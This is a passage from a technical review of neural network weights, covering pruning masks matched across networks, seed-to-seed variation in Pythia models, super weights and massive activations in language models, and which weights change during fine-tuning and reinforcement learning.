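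The matching itself takes more computation, because both full networks must train to the end and A must also be pruned repeatedly. Adnan and colleagues present it as a way to understand tickets, not to save computation. They also tried matching the fully trained A to a partly trained B. With 90% of a standard ResNet-20's weights removed, accuracy was 89.2% with a match at epoch 5, 89.5% with a match at the end of training, and 88.8% with no reordering. With 95% removed, accuracy was 87.4% with the early match, 88.3% with the match at the end, and 87.3% with no reordering. The early match therefore gave almost no benefit at 95% sparsity, where the match at the end helped more than it did at 90%.

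Wider networks are easier to match. The next table shows how much of the gap between the unpermuted mask and A's own ticket the reordering closed on CIFAR-100, with 97% of the weights removed and starting weights from epoch 50:

| ResNet-20 width | A with its own mask | B with the permuted mask | B with the unpermuted mask | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 56.9% | 52.6% | 49.2% | 45% |
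| 4 times | 74.2% | 71.9% | 68.7% | 59% |
| 8 times | 78.7% | 76.6% | 73.3% | 60% |
| 16 times | 81.1% | 79.6% | 76.9% | 64% |

Adnan and colleagues attribute the trend to better matching, and the loss barrier between the matched full networks did shrink with width. But some of the improvement could come from wider networks having more weights left after pruning, which makes the choice of weights less critical. The widest network has roughly 256 times as many weights as the standard one, so a mask that keeps 3% of them still leaves about 2 million, several times more than the whole standard network has.

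A network trained with a matched mask can compute a different function from the network the mask came from. Evci and colleagues had found that training a ticket leads back to the solution the ticket came from. Adnan and colleagues trained five ResNet-20s from different random starts, each with its own reordering of one mask that removed 90% of the weights. The five networks disagreed on 10.7% of the CIFAR-10 test images, compared with 3.5% for five runs of the original ticket. Combining the five networks' predictions gave 91.8% accuracy, slightly more than the 91.4% from combining the five ticket runs, even though each network alone was almost two points less accurate than a ticket.

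### One permutation for the whole of training

If neurons settle into their roles early, a pairing computed at the end of training should also fit the networks as they were earlier. Sharma and colleagues tested this with pairs of VGG-16 networks that had different starting weights and data orders. Without matching, the error on the line between two trained networks rose about 70 percentage points above the error at the ends. With one pairing, computed from the finished networks, the barrier was only 3 to 8 points at every stage of training. (The very start says little, because untrained networks are already at guessing level and have no accuracy to lose.)

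Sharma and colleagues also applied the branching test to both networks, copying each partway through training and finishing the copies with new data orders. When the copies were made after about epoch 5, the pairing computed from the original networks still connected a copy of one to a copy of the other with a low barrier. Two copies of the same network also end up linearly connected when made after this point. A new data order therefore does not seem to reassign the neurons' roles on any large scale from then on.

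However, a pairing that fits partly trained networks is hard to find at that stage. Weight matching did not remove the barrier between such networks until about epoch 80 of 150. Activation matching found good pairings sooner, and the layers nearest the input settled first. Weight matching also depended on the large weights. Deleting the smallest weights before computing the pairing did little harm, while deleting the same number at random made the pairing worse. The weights that magnitude pruning keeps are therefore also the ones that best identify a neuron's counterpart in another network.

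Sharma and colleagues also moved masks between networks, a year before Adnan and colleagues. They rewound the weights of VGG-16 to epoch 5 and applied another network's mask after matching the two networks' neurons. The masked network reached the full network's accuracy after as many as 12 rounds of pruning, which leaves 6.9% of the weights. Without matching, it did not reach that accuracy at any sparsity. The matched mask, made by repeated pruning, also preserved accuracy up to a higher sparsity than a mask made by pruning the network itself in one step.

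Sharma and colleagues found a higher barrier when they matched two pruned networks directly by their weights than when they used the pairing from the corresponding full networks. Studies that apply weight matching only to sparse networks may therefore underestimate how similar those networks are.

Neither group reports how many weights a reordered mask shares with the mask that repeatedly pruning the second network would have produced. They judged the masks by accuracy and loss barriers, which don't show whether the second network would have kept the same weights. The same limitation applies to masks moved between datasets. It would help to measure the overlap after matching and compare it with the overlap expected by chance, given how many weights each neuron keeps.

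Matching two networks also doesn't establish a correspondence between neurons that holds for every seed. Ito, Yamada and Kumagai (2025), in *Linear Mode Connectivity between Multiple Models modulo Permutation Symmetries*, point out that the original evidence for connecting networks by reordering their neurons covered only two networks at a time. Sharma and colleagues had matched two networks, A and B, separately to a third, C, and then measured the barrier between the reordered A and B. The barrier fell as the networks got wider, but stayed much higher than when they matched A and B directly. The direct and indirect pairings were also dissimilar, even in wide networks. For example, if neuron 7 in A is matched to neuron 212 in C, and that neuron to neuron 40 in B, matching A and B directly may still pair neuron 7 with a different neuron. The matching algorithms may be partly responsible, since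 failing to find a consistent pairing doesn't prove that none exists.

### A toy network whose features are visible

One-to-one matching assumes that each feature belongs to one neuron. In *Toy Combinatorial Interpretability Models Reveal Lottery Tickets in Early Feature Space*, Bebchuk and Shavit (2026) studied a network small enough to check this. The network learns to tell whether a logical formula is true. Each clause of the formula names four on-or-off inputs, and the formula is true if all four inputs of at least one clause are on.

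The inputs pass through a mixing step before they reach the hidden layer, so the raw weights look like noise. Multiplying the weight matrix by the mixing matrix shows how strongly each neuron responds to each original input. Neurons with positive output weights come to detect a clause by responding positively to all four of its inputs. Neurons with negative output weights develop one positive and three negative responses. These patterns are the codes mentioned earlier. Bebchuk and Shavit call the combination of one neuron and one clause a location. A location is near a code if at most one of its four responses has the wrong sign or is too weak.

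They trained a network with 32 hidden neurons, used a score based on second derivatives to choose half of its first-layer weights, and reset those weights. Every neuron kept the same number, so the mask differed from a random one only in which weights it kept. The results are averages over five seeds and three kinds of mixing:

| First-layer mask | Accuracy | Final codes already near at the start | Full network's codes rebuilt on the same neuron |
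|---|---|---|---|
| Random half | 73.6% | 54.6% | 20.0% |
| Ticket, weights reset to the start | 76.7% | 69.3% | 52.8% |
| Ticket, weights reset to epoch 10 | 76.9% | 78.9% | 54.3% |

The full network reached 77.1%. Four random signs fall within one sign of a given code 5 times in 16 (31%), so even under the random mask, training tended to complete patterns that were already nearly complete. The ticket strengthened this tendency. Under either mask, 37% of all locations were near a suitable code, but the ticket's near-codes were more often in the places where training later built codes.

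The outcome depended on crowding as well as proximity, because a neuron can hold codes for several clauses that interfere with one another. Locations that started near a code were more likely to lose it if their neuron was crowded. In one run, retraining moved the code for a clause from a neuron that would have held four codes to a less crowded one. Codes moved often enough that the share rebuilt on any neuron was consistently higher than the share rebuilt on their original neuron.

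These networks started with the same weights, so neuron order didn't cause the moves. Individual codes moved to other neurons while the rest of the codes on the original neuron stayed. Reordering whole neurons can't undo that, which suggests that even perfect neuron matching would underestimate the similarity between two networks whose neurons each carry several features.

Bebchuk and Shavit then used the codes to choose masks. Their probes ranked locations by how near they were to a code, how fast they moved towards one early in training, or both, and kept the weights that contributed most to the best locations. They compared these masks with ones chosen by magnitude, SNIP, GraSP and SynFlow at the start of training and at several points in the first 20 epochs, for networks of 16 and 32 neurons at sparsities of 50%, 75% and 90%. The probes won most of the comparisons on both accuracy and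 the number of codes recovered, and SNIP, GraSP and SynFlow did not match them. The probes' lead over magnitude was larger in codes recovered than in accuracy, where it was narrow and magnitude caught up later in training.

This is evidence that useful information about the final mask exists before the weights' sizes show it. But the experimenters wrote the formula and supply the probes with the clauses and target patterns, while SNIP uses only a batch of examples. The probes' success is therefore compatible with the argument that a good mask needs information about the task, and it offers no direct way to choose weights for a network whose features are unknown.

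In the toy study, some of the probes' masks shared fewer weights with the trained network's mask than masks based on starting magnitude did, yet led to better accuracy or more codes. The trained network's mask worked best when the experimenters reset each weight to its own earlier value, but it lost part of its advantage when they drew new starting values.

Bebchuk and Shavit describe their network as a model organism and do not expect the same codes to appear in other architectures. They also consider the problem of translating a good location into a set of weights only partly solved, because different ways of doing so preserved accuracy but changed the number of codes. In their largest networks, with 128 to 256 neurons, every selection rule they tried at that size came close to the maximum accuracy, so the choice of rule mattered mainly in smaller networks.

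### Language models that agree without matched weights

Researchers can't view the features of large networks this way, but they can still compare what the networks do. Two recent studies used versions of Pythia, a family of open language models, trained with several seeds. Each seed changed both the starting weights and the data order. The models have between 14 and 410 million weights, which is small by current standards.

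Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the probabilities that five seeds of each size assign to the next token (a word or piece of a word). Their measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two models give every token the same probability:

divergence = Σ p(token) · log(p(token) / q(token))

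If one model gives two possible tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and another gives them 0.6 and 0.4, the divergence is about 0.23 with natural logarithms, although both models prefer the same token.

For about 16 steps, the models trained from different seeds stayed close to uniform guessing. They then converged sharply until about step 256, as they all learned how common each token is. They diverged from then until about step 2,000, while learning to use context. After that, the larger models slowly converged again, but the smallest ended about as far apart as they had begun. The models' average prediction error fell throughout, so each was getting closer to the real distribution of text even while they diverged from one another.

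Agreement between seeds at the end of training was also uneven. It was high for frequent tokens and for function words such as determiners and pronouns, and lower for nouns, verbs and adjectives. For rare tokens, the seeds ended further apart than they had been before training. Fehlauer and colleagues measured this on 4,662 tokens of English text and found similar later phases in a set of BERT models.

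van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, compared answers to multiple-choice questions across ten seeds of each size. They used Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance much as a chance baseline does for masks:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa peaked at about 0.7 near step 1,000, then settled at about 0.5 from around step 10,000 to the end. For questions with four equally popular answers, chance agreement is 25%, so a kappa of 0.5 means that two seeds give the same answer about 63% of the time. The early peak probably occurs because all the models at first fall back on the same incorrect answers, as van der Wal and colleagues suggest. Average accuracy varied little between seeds, apart from two runs of the largest model that had sudden loss spikes, so two seeds can score about the same while disagreeing on more than a third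 of the questions.

The same study examined the models' internals only through summaries. In most runs, statistics such as the overall size and spread of the weights passed through similar phases at similar steps. Small classifiers trained on the models' internal values could extract grammatical and other linguistic information about equally well from every seed. Both results are possible even if the important weights differ between seeds and the neurons don't match. Fitting each classifier separately also adds some variation to the comparison. This variation could be measured by fitting several classifiers to a single model, then subtracted from the spread between seeds to estimate how much comes from the language models.

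Neither study matched neurons, so the Pythia results don't show how closely the weights would correspond if the neurons were reordered. The results do show that similar behaviour is poor evidence that the important weights are in similar positions. Even the few channels that carry extreme values can differ between Pythia seeds, although those channels and a handful of weights connected with them can be indispensable to a single trained model.

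## Single weights and channels that a language model depends on

Some language models depend so heavily on one weight that they can't write coherent text without it. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) named such a weight a "super weight" in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*. Few weights could be more important, if importance is measured by the damage that removal causes, so super weights are a good test of whether an important weight keeps its position when the model is trained again, and of how early it can be recognized.

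### How one weight produces a massive activation

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each token, and each place in the list is called a channel. The model is a series of blocks that read the list, compute something from it and add the result back. Attention blocks bring in information from other tokens, while MLP blocks process each token separately. An MLP block turns the list into several thousand hidden values x, then uses an output matrix W to compute the amount it adds to each channel j:

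yⱼ = Σₖ Wⱼₖ · xₖ

The output in channel j is usually a sum of many small terms that partly cancel. With 10,000 hidden values of about 0.1 and weights of about 0.01, all with random signs, the sum is typically about 0.1. But if one hidden value is 300 and its weight to channel j is 2, that term alone is 600, thousands of times larger than the usual sum.

In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) described unusually large activations, some of them 100,000 times larger than others in the model. They found that these activations stay nearly constant whatever the input.

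In the example, deleting the weight of 2 removes 600 from the channel. Deleting an ordinary weight of 0.01 on the same hidden value removes only 3, and deleting another weight of 2 on a hidden value of 0.1 removes 0.2. A super weight must have both a large value and a large input, so looking at magnitude alone is a poor way to find one. Optimal Brain Damage took the inputs into account for the same reason.

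Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced the source of the large hidden value in Llama 2 7B. The block computes each hidden value by multiplying two weighted sums of its input. For the neurons involved, the two sets of weights point in nearly the same direction, so the product grows roughly with the square of the input's strength in that direction. The affected channels all respond to nearly the same direction, which explains why they spike together, in almost fixed ratios and for only a few tokens.

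An, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models*, found that the spikes occur mostly at the first token in the text or at tokens with little meaning, such as full stops. In Llama 2 7B, they traced the spikes to unusually large weights in the second layer that write to channels 1415 and 2533. Yu and colleagues had already listed a super weight in that layer of the same model that writes to channel 2533.

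### How later layers use it

Blocks only add to the list, so a massive activation stays there until a later block cancels it. In Llama 2 7B it appears in the fourth of 64 blocks and disappears in the 62nd, which adds a value of similar size and opposite sign. The blocks in between typically change the affected channels by only a hundredth to a thousandth as much.

Before each block reads the list, a normalization step rescales it. For a list h with d channels, the common version is

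h → √d · h / ‖h‖

where ‖h‖ is the length of the list as a vector. Suppose 4,095 channels hold values of about 1 or −1 and one holds 1,000. After rescaling, the large one is about 64 and the others are about 0.06. Without the large value, the others would have stayed near 1. The massive activation therefore drowns out the rest of the token's content, and later blocks receive almost the same input from this token in every text. Sun, Canziani and colleagues compare this to an extra set of parameters.

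Attention layers use this constant input. Each attention head assigns the tokens it can see attention weights that sum to one, even when none of the tokens is relevant. An and colleagues found that tokens with massive activations receive much of this attention but contribute unusually small values. By attending to such a token, called an attention sink, a head can reduce how much it adds from other tokens.

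Researchers still dispute how closely massive activations and attention sinks depend on each other. Yu and colleagues found that attention sinks persisted after they removed the super weights. *Towards Understanding Massive Activations in Attention Sink Mechanism* also questions the view that massive activations are the main cause of attention sinks, and argues that both limit how much attention mixes tokens.

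### Locating super weights with one forward pass

Yu and colleagues' method needs a single prompt and no training data:

1. Run the prompt through the model and record the largest input and the largest output of the MLP output matrix in each layer.
2. Find a layer where both spike. The position of the large output gives the weight's row, and the position of the large input gives its column.
3. Set that weight to zero and repeat until the largest activations have shrunk greatly.

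In Llama-7B, a model from 2023, the super weight is at row 3968 and column 7003 of the output matrix in the third layer. Most of the models examined had at most three super weights, and none had more than six. The table shows the effect of removing the one in Llama-7B. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens the model is choosing among, so lower is better.

| Change to Llama-7B | Average accuracy on seven tests | Perplexity on WikiText-2 |
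|---|---|---|
| None | 70.1% | 5.7 |
| 7,000 other very large weights removed | 69.2% | 6.1 |
| Super weight removed | 35.1% | 1,211 |
| Super weight removed, massive activation restored | 50.1% | 721 |

Removing all of the 7,000 other weights did little harm, even though some were larger than the super weight. Restoring the massive activation by hand recovered only about two-fifths of the lost accuracy, so the super weight must also affect the model in other ways. It may do so through the other tokens, since the same weight processes every token. Without it, the model gave much more probability to common words and punctuation. After "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model gave "cold" a probability of 81%, while the damaged model's most likely next word was "the", at 9%.

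### The 2026 replication

In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (July 2026), Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag repeated the removal experiment on newer models and tested whether one prompt is enough to find the right weights. They ran 1,000 passages of text through OLMo-1B, an open model with 1.28 billion weights, and recorded which positions produced the largest spikes. Nine positions appeared for all 1,000 passages. The next most frequent appeared for 63%, and only 58 positions appeared at all. The model's MLP output matrices have about 268 million positions, so chance could not produce such agreement.

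However, the model may not depend on every weight that recurs in all the passages. Yu and colleagues listed only two super weights for this model, and Subramanian and colleagues removed only two, so it is unknown how much harm removing the other recurring weights would do.

Removing the published coordinates did severe damage in all five models they tried:

| Model | Weights removed | Perplexity before | Perplexity after | Accuracy on ARC-Easy before | Accuracy after |
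|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 2 | 13.1 | 47,951 | 60.6% | 27.0% |
| OLMo-7B | 2 | 9.6 | 42,024 | 73.3% | 60.5% |
| Phi-3-mini | 6 | 9.5 | 3,543 | 81.9% | 34.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 1 | 8.1 | infinite | 80.3% | 25.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 3 | 7.4 | infinite | 80.8% | 25.1% |

ARC-Easy is a set of science questions with four possible answers, so guessing gives an accuracy of about 25%. The perplexity of OLMo-1B rose 3,663-fold. OLMo-7B kept much of its accuracy, which Subramanian and colleagues attribute to its size. But Yu and colleagues listed four super weights for OLMo-7B, and two of them were left in place, which may also have helped preserve its accuracy.

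In five other models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, Subramanian and colleagues chose two weights by magnitude instead. Removing these had no measurable effect, even though the largest weights in one model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, were about 1.2, compared with 0.83 in OLMo-1B. Subramanian and colleagues conclude that super weights are not universal, but the experiment mainly shows that magnitude doesn't identify them. A search for activation spikes might have found critical weights in these models.

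*Language models are getting harder to kill* (Wesel, 2025), a post on the company Ceramic's blog, gives better evidence that some models lack super weights. Wesel searched for spikes in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many parallel MLPs, called experts. All the models had candidate super weights, but only Qwen3-MoE stopped producing coherent text when Wesel removed them.

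Its three critical weights were in experts that other researchers had found to be critical as a whole. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* describes such experts in several open models. Some of Wesel's spikes appeared with one particular prompt but disappeared in the average over 100 varied prompts. A single forward pass can therefore reveal candidates, but only removing them shows whether the model depends on them.

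### Training only the super weights

If a model depends on a few weights, they might seem the best ones to adjust when fine-tuning it. Subramanian and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning OLMo-1B on ARC-Easy while freezing everything except a chosen set of weights:

| What they trained | Number of trained values | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 60.7% |
| "Super weights" | 100 | 25.3% |
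| "Super weights" | 4,096 | 26.3% |
| 4,096 "super weights" and their neighbours in the matrix | 36,864 | 25.6% |
| Random positions in the MLP output matrices | 4,096 | 64.2% |
| LoRA on the MLP output matrices | 1.3 million | 68.8% |

Training only the "super weights" reduced the model to guessing, while training the same number of randomly chosen weights improved its accuracy by 3.5 points. That gain comes from a single seed and may not be reliable, since ordinary LoRA averaged 62.9% over ten seeds in one of the paper's experiments and scored 66.9% in another. But a 4-point variation can't explain the 38-point gap between training random weights and training "super weights".

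The result may not be about super weights in the strict sense. The paper's methods section describes choosing the trained positions by magnitude, but its discussion of limitations describes using Yu and colleagues' coordinates. That list has only two entries for OLMo-1B, so nearly all the trained positions must have come from some other ranking, and most were probably just large weights.

Step size may explain much of the failure. AdamW, the optimizer in these experiments, tends to move every weight by a similar distance per step, whatever the size of its gradient. In the earlier example, changing a weight that multiplies the hidden value of 300 by 0.01 shifts the channel by 3, while the same change to a weight that multiplies a hidden value of 0.1 shifts it by 0.001. Subramanian and colleagues suggest a feedback loop in which large weights cause large activations, large gradients and further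 divergence, but they have not proved this. They used one learning rate throughout, so smaller steps might have avoided the collapse. Yu and colleagues found that slightly enlarging the super weight in Llama-7B raised average accuracy from 70.1% to 70.5%, although they picked the enlargement that scored best on the same tests.

Whether these weights matter therefore depends on which of the three senses is meant. Removing a super weight ruins the model, so it matters in the first sense. Training only a set of large weights that probably includes it gave the worst results of the sets tried, much as training only the principal weights did in Zhu and colleagues' experiments. Fine-tuning doesn't need to change it, since ordinary LoRA improved OLMo-1B while training only additions to the attention matrices and leaving every MLP weight unchanged, including the super weight. Training weights at random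 positions worked adequately here, as training random subsets also does in some reinforcement learning.

### Different seeds, different channels

All 1,000 passages went through the same trained weights, so the result shows that the critical positions are stable across inputs but doesn't show whether another training run would produce them again. Yu and colleagues also found that two instruction-tuned models had super weights at the same coordinates as their pretrained originals, but those models were trained starting from the originals' weights.

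McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026), in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, compared training runs with different seeds in October 2026. They identified the three channels with the largest values at the attention sink:

| Place | Pythia-410m, default seed | Pythia-410m, seed 1 | Pythia-410m, seed 2 | Their own model of 51 million weights, seed 1337 | The same model, seed 2024 |
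|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 357 | 110 | 424 | 207 | 263 |
| Second | 130 | 345 | 584 | 399 | 114 |
| Third | 966 | 27 | 216 | 308 | 399 |

No two of the three Pythia-410m runs share a channel. This is what one would expect if all 1,024 channels were equally likely, since three random sets of three would have no overlap about 97% of the time. But three runs are too few to detect a mild preference for some channels. The smaller model has 512 channels, and its two runs share channel 399. Two random sets would share at least one channel just under 2% of the time, so this is weak evidence that something other than chance can favour a channel.

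Permutation symmetry applies to channels as well as hidden neurons, as long as every block reorders them in the same way. Channel 357 in one run might have the same function as channel 110 in another. But McClendon and colleagues also found that the number of sink channels, the layer where the massive activation first appears and the position of the sink token varied between seeds, which reordering channels can't explain.

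When the channel changes, a different set of weights writes to it, because only one row of each attention or MLP output matrix writes to a given channel. In Pythia-410m, these rows contain about 123,000 weights per channel across 24 layers. The rows that write to channels 357 and 110 share no weights, so a super weight feeding one can't have the same coordinates as a super weight feeding the other. McClendon and colleagues did not look for super weights in these runs, but Yu and colleagues' list supports the link between super weights and channels. All four super weights in OLMo-7B are in row 269, although they are in four different layers, from near the start of the model to near the end. A list of super weights therefore applies only to one trained model and the versions fine-tuned from it.

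Further training can also replace weights that a finished model can't work without. In the 51-million-weight model, McClendon and colleagues set all the writer rows of the leading channel to zero and resumed training. The channel grew back within a few hundred steps.

The attention sink also doesn't depend on a single channel. Partway through the training of Pythia-410m, removing any one of the top three channels lowered the average share of attention on the sink by at most 0.015. Removing all three lowered it by 0.08, about three times the sum of the separate effects. This experiment measured attention, not text quality, so it doesn't contradict the finding that deleting super weights damages other models.

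### When the winners settle

Within a run, the channels that finish with the highest rank can be identified early. In the default run of Pythia-410m, the final top three channels already held the top three places by about step 4,000 of 143,000 (3% of training) and kept them to the end. In the 51-million-weight model, the top channel changed from 221 to 308 and then to 207, which stayed first from about step 5,000 of 40,000. Unlike the Early-Bird stopping rule, these measurements compare early rankings directly with the final one.

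The rest of the ranking was less settled. At step 8,000, the correlation between the channels' ranks and their final ranks was only about 0.5 to 0.7. One channel ranked fourth for a time and later collapsed. From step 16,000 to the end, the top three channels' share of the sink token's total squared size grew from 55% to 99%.

Large individual weights emerge early too. Ding (2026), in *A Two-Parameter Weibull Framework for Diagnosing Transformer Weight Distributions*, examined about 14 million weights of Pythia-70m during training. At step 1, the largest weights were no larger than expected from the overall distribution. By step 5,000, one weight had reached about 1.0, nearly ten times the 99th percentile (the size that only 1% of the weights exceed), and by step 143,000 the outlier was at 1.2, or 14 times the 99th percentile.

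Ding found similar outliers in all eight models examined and calls them super weights, but did not remove them to test their effect. Subramanian and colleagues removed large weights from five models without harm, so size alone isn't enough to call a weight a super weight.

Why one channel wins and another collapses is unknown. McClendon and colleagues compared the force that makes a channel's writer rows grow with the weight decay that shrinks them. If w is the list of weights in those rows and g is their gradient, the growth force is

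G = −(w · g) / ‖w‖²

and the rows grow when G is larger than the weight-decay setting, which was 0.01 for Pythia. With raw gradients, G was only about 0.0001, even for the large channels. But AdamW divides each gradient by its recent typical size, which strengthens small, persistent gradients. After that correction, G was above 0.01 for the group of large channels and near zero for random ones.

This explains how a large channel stays large, but not which channels do, because the channels that later collapsed had similar values of G. Other explanations also failed. For example, the number of surviving channels was unrelated to the total attention on the sink. None of these tests checked whether the channel that eventually survives already has an advantage in the starting weights.

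### Predicting that a channel will form, and predicting which one

Massive activations are absent at the start of training, but their growth is regular. Gallego-Feliciano, McClendon and colleagues (2025), in *Hidden Dynamics of Massive Activations in Transformer Training*, followed them through the training of nine Pythia models with between 14 million and 12 billion weights. For each layer they measured the ratio of the largest activation to the median one. A single formula fitted the growth of this ratio closely in 188 layers:

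ratio at step t = A · e^(−λx) · log(x) + K, where x = γt + t₀

K is the level at which the ratio eventually settles, A sets the curve's height, λ its rate of decay, and γ and t₀ its timing. In most middle layers the ratio was still rising when training ended, while in the first and last few layers it peaked early and then fell. The ratio can rise even as the massive activation shrinks, if the median shrinks faster, as McClendon and colleagues later observed.

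Gallego-Feliciano and colleagues then tried to predict the five numbers from the model's design, such as its width, its number of attention heads and the depth of the layer. A score of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means no better than always guessing the average. The best scores were 0.85 for K, which sets the final level, 0.66 for λ, 0.48 for A, 0.45 for t₀ and only 0.06 for γ, which has the most influence on when the peak occurs. Predictions may be less accurate for new models, because the 188 layers came from only nine models of one family, and a test layer could come from the same model as the layers used to fit the predictor.

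Other work supports the prediction that a massive activation will form in a standard transformer. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* reports that, across model families, massive activations first emerge in a specific layer. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) gave models of 160 and 290 million weights a separate, protected stream for their answers, and the massive activation formed again inside that stream. But Sun, Canziani and colleagues suppressed massive activations by altering the normalization, with no loss in language modelling. A finished model may therefore depend on a massive activation even though a model trained differently would do just as well without one.

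None of this predicts which channel will carry the massive activation. The three Pythia-410m runs had the same design, but their leading channels were 357, 110 and 424, so no method that uses only the design could have predicted all three. Before the starting weights are drawn, the channels are interchangeable, and a guess at the leading one would be right about once in 1,024 tries. The starting weights might narrow the choice, but these runs can't show whether they do, because the seeds changed both the starting weights and the data order. Training several copies from the same starting weights with different data orders would separate the two effects. If the same channels led every time, a score computed before training could in principle identify them.

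## Which weights of a pretrained model change in fine-tuning

All fine-tuning runs on the same model start from the same trained weights, so we can compare their weights by position without matching neurons. The shared start also makes agreement between runs weaker evidence that the changed weights suit the task, since two runs may change the same weights only because of a property those weights already had, such as being small.

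### Pruning a pretrained model for one task

Early work examined which weights could be removed from a pretrained model. Gordon, Duh and Andrews (2020) found that BERT could be pruned once, during pretraining, instead of separately for each later task. Iurada, Occhiena and Tommasi (2025), in *A Second-Order Perspective on Pruning at Initialization and Knowledge Transfer*, cited that result and ran a related test on vision models. They used ten tasks, each made up of ten ImageNet classes from a category such as foods, birds or vehicles. For each task, they used its data to prune a pretrained ResNet-50 or vision transformer to sparsities between 36% and 83%, then measured the pruned model's accuracy on that task and on the other nine.

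With a suitable score, accuracy on the nine other tasks held up about as well as on the task used for pruning. For ResNet-50, these scores were magnitude and an approximation of Hassibi and Stork's score that keeps the cross terms within each layer. For the transformers, that approximation also worked, but magnitude was less reliable than a score resembling Optimal Brain Damage. Pruning with SNIP or GraSP reduced accuracy much faster, perhaps because both depend on the gradient, which is small once a model is well trained. Retraining the pruned network on the task used for pruning never reduced accuracy on the others and often raised it.

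Part of this result is automatic, because magnitude pruning ignores the data and so gives the same mask for every task. Only the curvature-based scores test whether data from one task can be used to find weights that are dispensable for another. Iurada and colleagues also used the same images for pruning, retraining and evaluation, and some of their models had learned all hundred classes in pretraining. The experiment supports a shared set of dispensable weights for tasks close to the pretraining data, but it provides little evidence about tasks far from that data.

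### What reinforcement learning changes

Mukherjee and colleagues compared ten published language models before and after reinforcement learning with seven algorithms, where every weight was free to change. As reported earlier, 68.5% to 96.0% of the weights were unchanged. In DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which was trained for more than 8,000 steps, 86.0% were unchanged. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate given answers, left only 6% to 15% unchanged.

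The changes were spread almost evenly across layers and matrix types, except for the normalization layers, which hardly changed. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) also finds sparser updates from reinforcement learning than from supervised fine-tuning, but reports that most of them fall in the intermediate layers. If the changes are that uneven, a chance baseline computed over the whole model is too low.

Mukherjee and colleagues then repeated the training with the same data and settings, updating only the weights that had changed the first time. They did this with two algorithms, DPO and PRIME. DPO learns from pairs of better and worse answers collected in advance, while PRIME learns from answers the model generates during training and rewards individual steps of reasoning.

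| Algorithm | Test | All weights trained | Only the updated set trained | Final weights equal in the two models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | average of five question sets | 40.3% | 41.9% | 94.0% |
| PRIME | MATH500 | 69.8% | 72.2% | 90.5% |

The gain on MATH500 is 12 questions out of 500, so it may be noise. The agreement between the final weights is inflated by the frozen weights, which match by construction. If the frozen share was 77%, as in the published PRIME model, 90.5% agreement means that about 59% of the trained weights reached the same value. For DPO, the figure would be about 68% if the frozen share was 81.4%, as in a published model. All the weights matched when the tolerance was 0.0001 instead of 0.00001, but the wider tolerance also misses one-step changes to bfloat16 weights with a magnitude below about 0.016.

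Training only the weights in the updated set is enough to reproduce the result, and it leads to roughly the same solution. But the experiment did not compare this set with random sets of the same size.

### Overlap between runs

Mukherjee and colleagues compared three pairs of fine-tuning runs to see whether the same weights change each time. One pair differed only in the seed and another only in the data. Both of these pairs used DPO and started from the same 8-billion-weight Tulu 3 model. In the third pair, a DPO run and the published PRIME run started from the same 7-billion-weight model but differed in seed, data and algorithm.

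| What differed | Weights changed in each run | Share of each run's changed weights that the other also changed | Chance | Excess over chance, as a share of the largest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | 36.7% and 36.7% | 60.5% and 60.6% | 36.7% and 36.7% | 38% |
| Data | 36.7% and 14.6% | 26.7% and 67.1% | 14.6% and 36.7% | 48% |
| Seed, data and algorithm | 12.9% and 23.0% | 59.1% and 33.2% | 23.0% and 12.9% | 47% |

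The last column corrects the overlap for chance, as Cohen's kappa does for agreement. For the seeds, this gives (60.5 − 36.7) / (100 − 36.7), or 38%. In the data comparison, the smaller set can cover at most 14.6/36.7, or 39.8%, of the larger set, so the corrected overlap for the larger set is (26.7 − 14.6) / (39.8 − 14.6), or 48%. The smaller set gives the same figure.

All three overlaps are far above chance but far from complete. The corrected overlap was higher with new data than with a new seed, the opposite of what one would expect if the changed weights were the ones a task needs. Each row comes from a single pair of runs, so this order could be an accident, but it would make sense if the overlap came mainly from the shared starting weights.

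Measurements of the direction of the change show the opposite order. For each matrix in SmolLM2, a small language model, *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (2026) compares the 16 strongest directions of two updates. The overlap was 0.34 to 0.51 between seeds but only 0.12 to 0.13 between datasets. Updates from unrelated data, each treated as one long vector, are almost perpendicular, with a cosine similarity of 0.001 to 0.006. These runs used ordinary language-model training, not DPO, so the comparison with Mukherjee and colleagues' masks is loose. Still, two runs can change many of the same weights in unrelated ways.

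### Training length, data and learning rate

The set of updated weights grows during training. In the PRIME run, Mukherjee and colleagues saw the share of unchanged weights fall and then level off near 80%. About 7% of the weights changed between consecutive saved versions, and about 8.5% of the weights that ever changed had returned to their original values by the end. The researchers conjectured that longer training makes little further difference, citing DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

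Later measurements make this doubtful. Zhu and colleagues found that only 36% to 38% of the weights in a 1.5-billion-weight model were unchanged after more than 3,000 steps of reinforcement learning on mixed tasks. Shorter runs from the same model left 46% to 54% unchanged. *PRISM* (2026) counts a weight as changed if it moved by more than 1% of its size. By that rule, about 1.5% of the weights had changed at step 20 and 5% to 6% at step 960, although most of the total movement came in the first 200 to 400 steps. *PRISM* concludes that reinforcement learning does not work on a fixed subset of weights from the outset.

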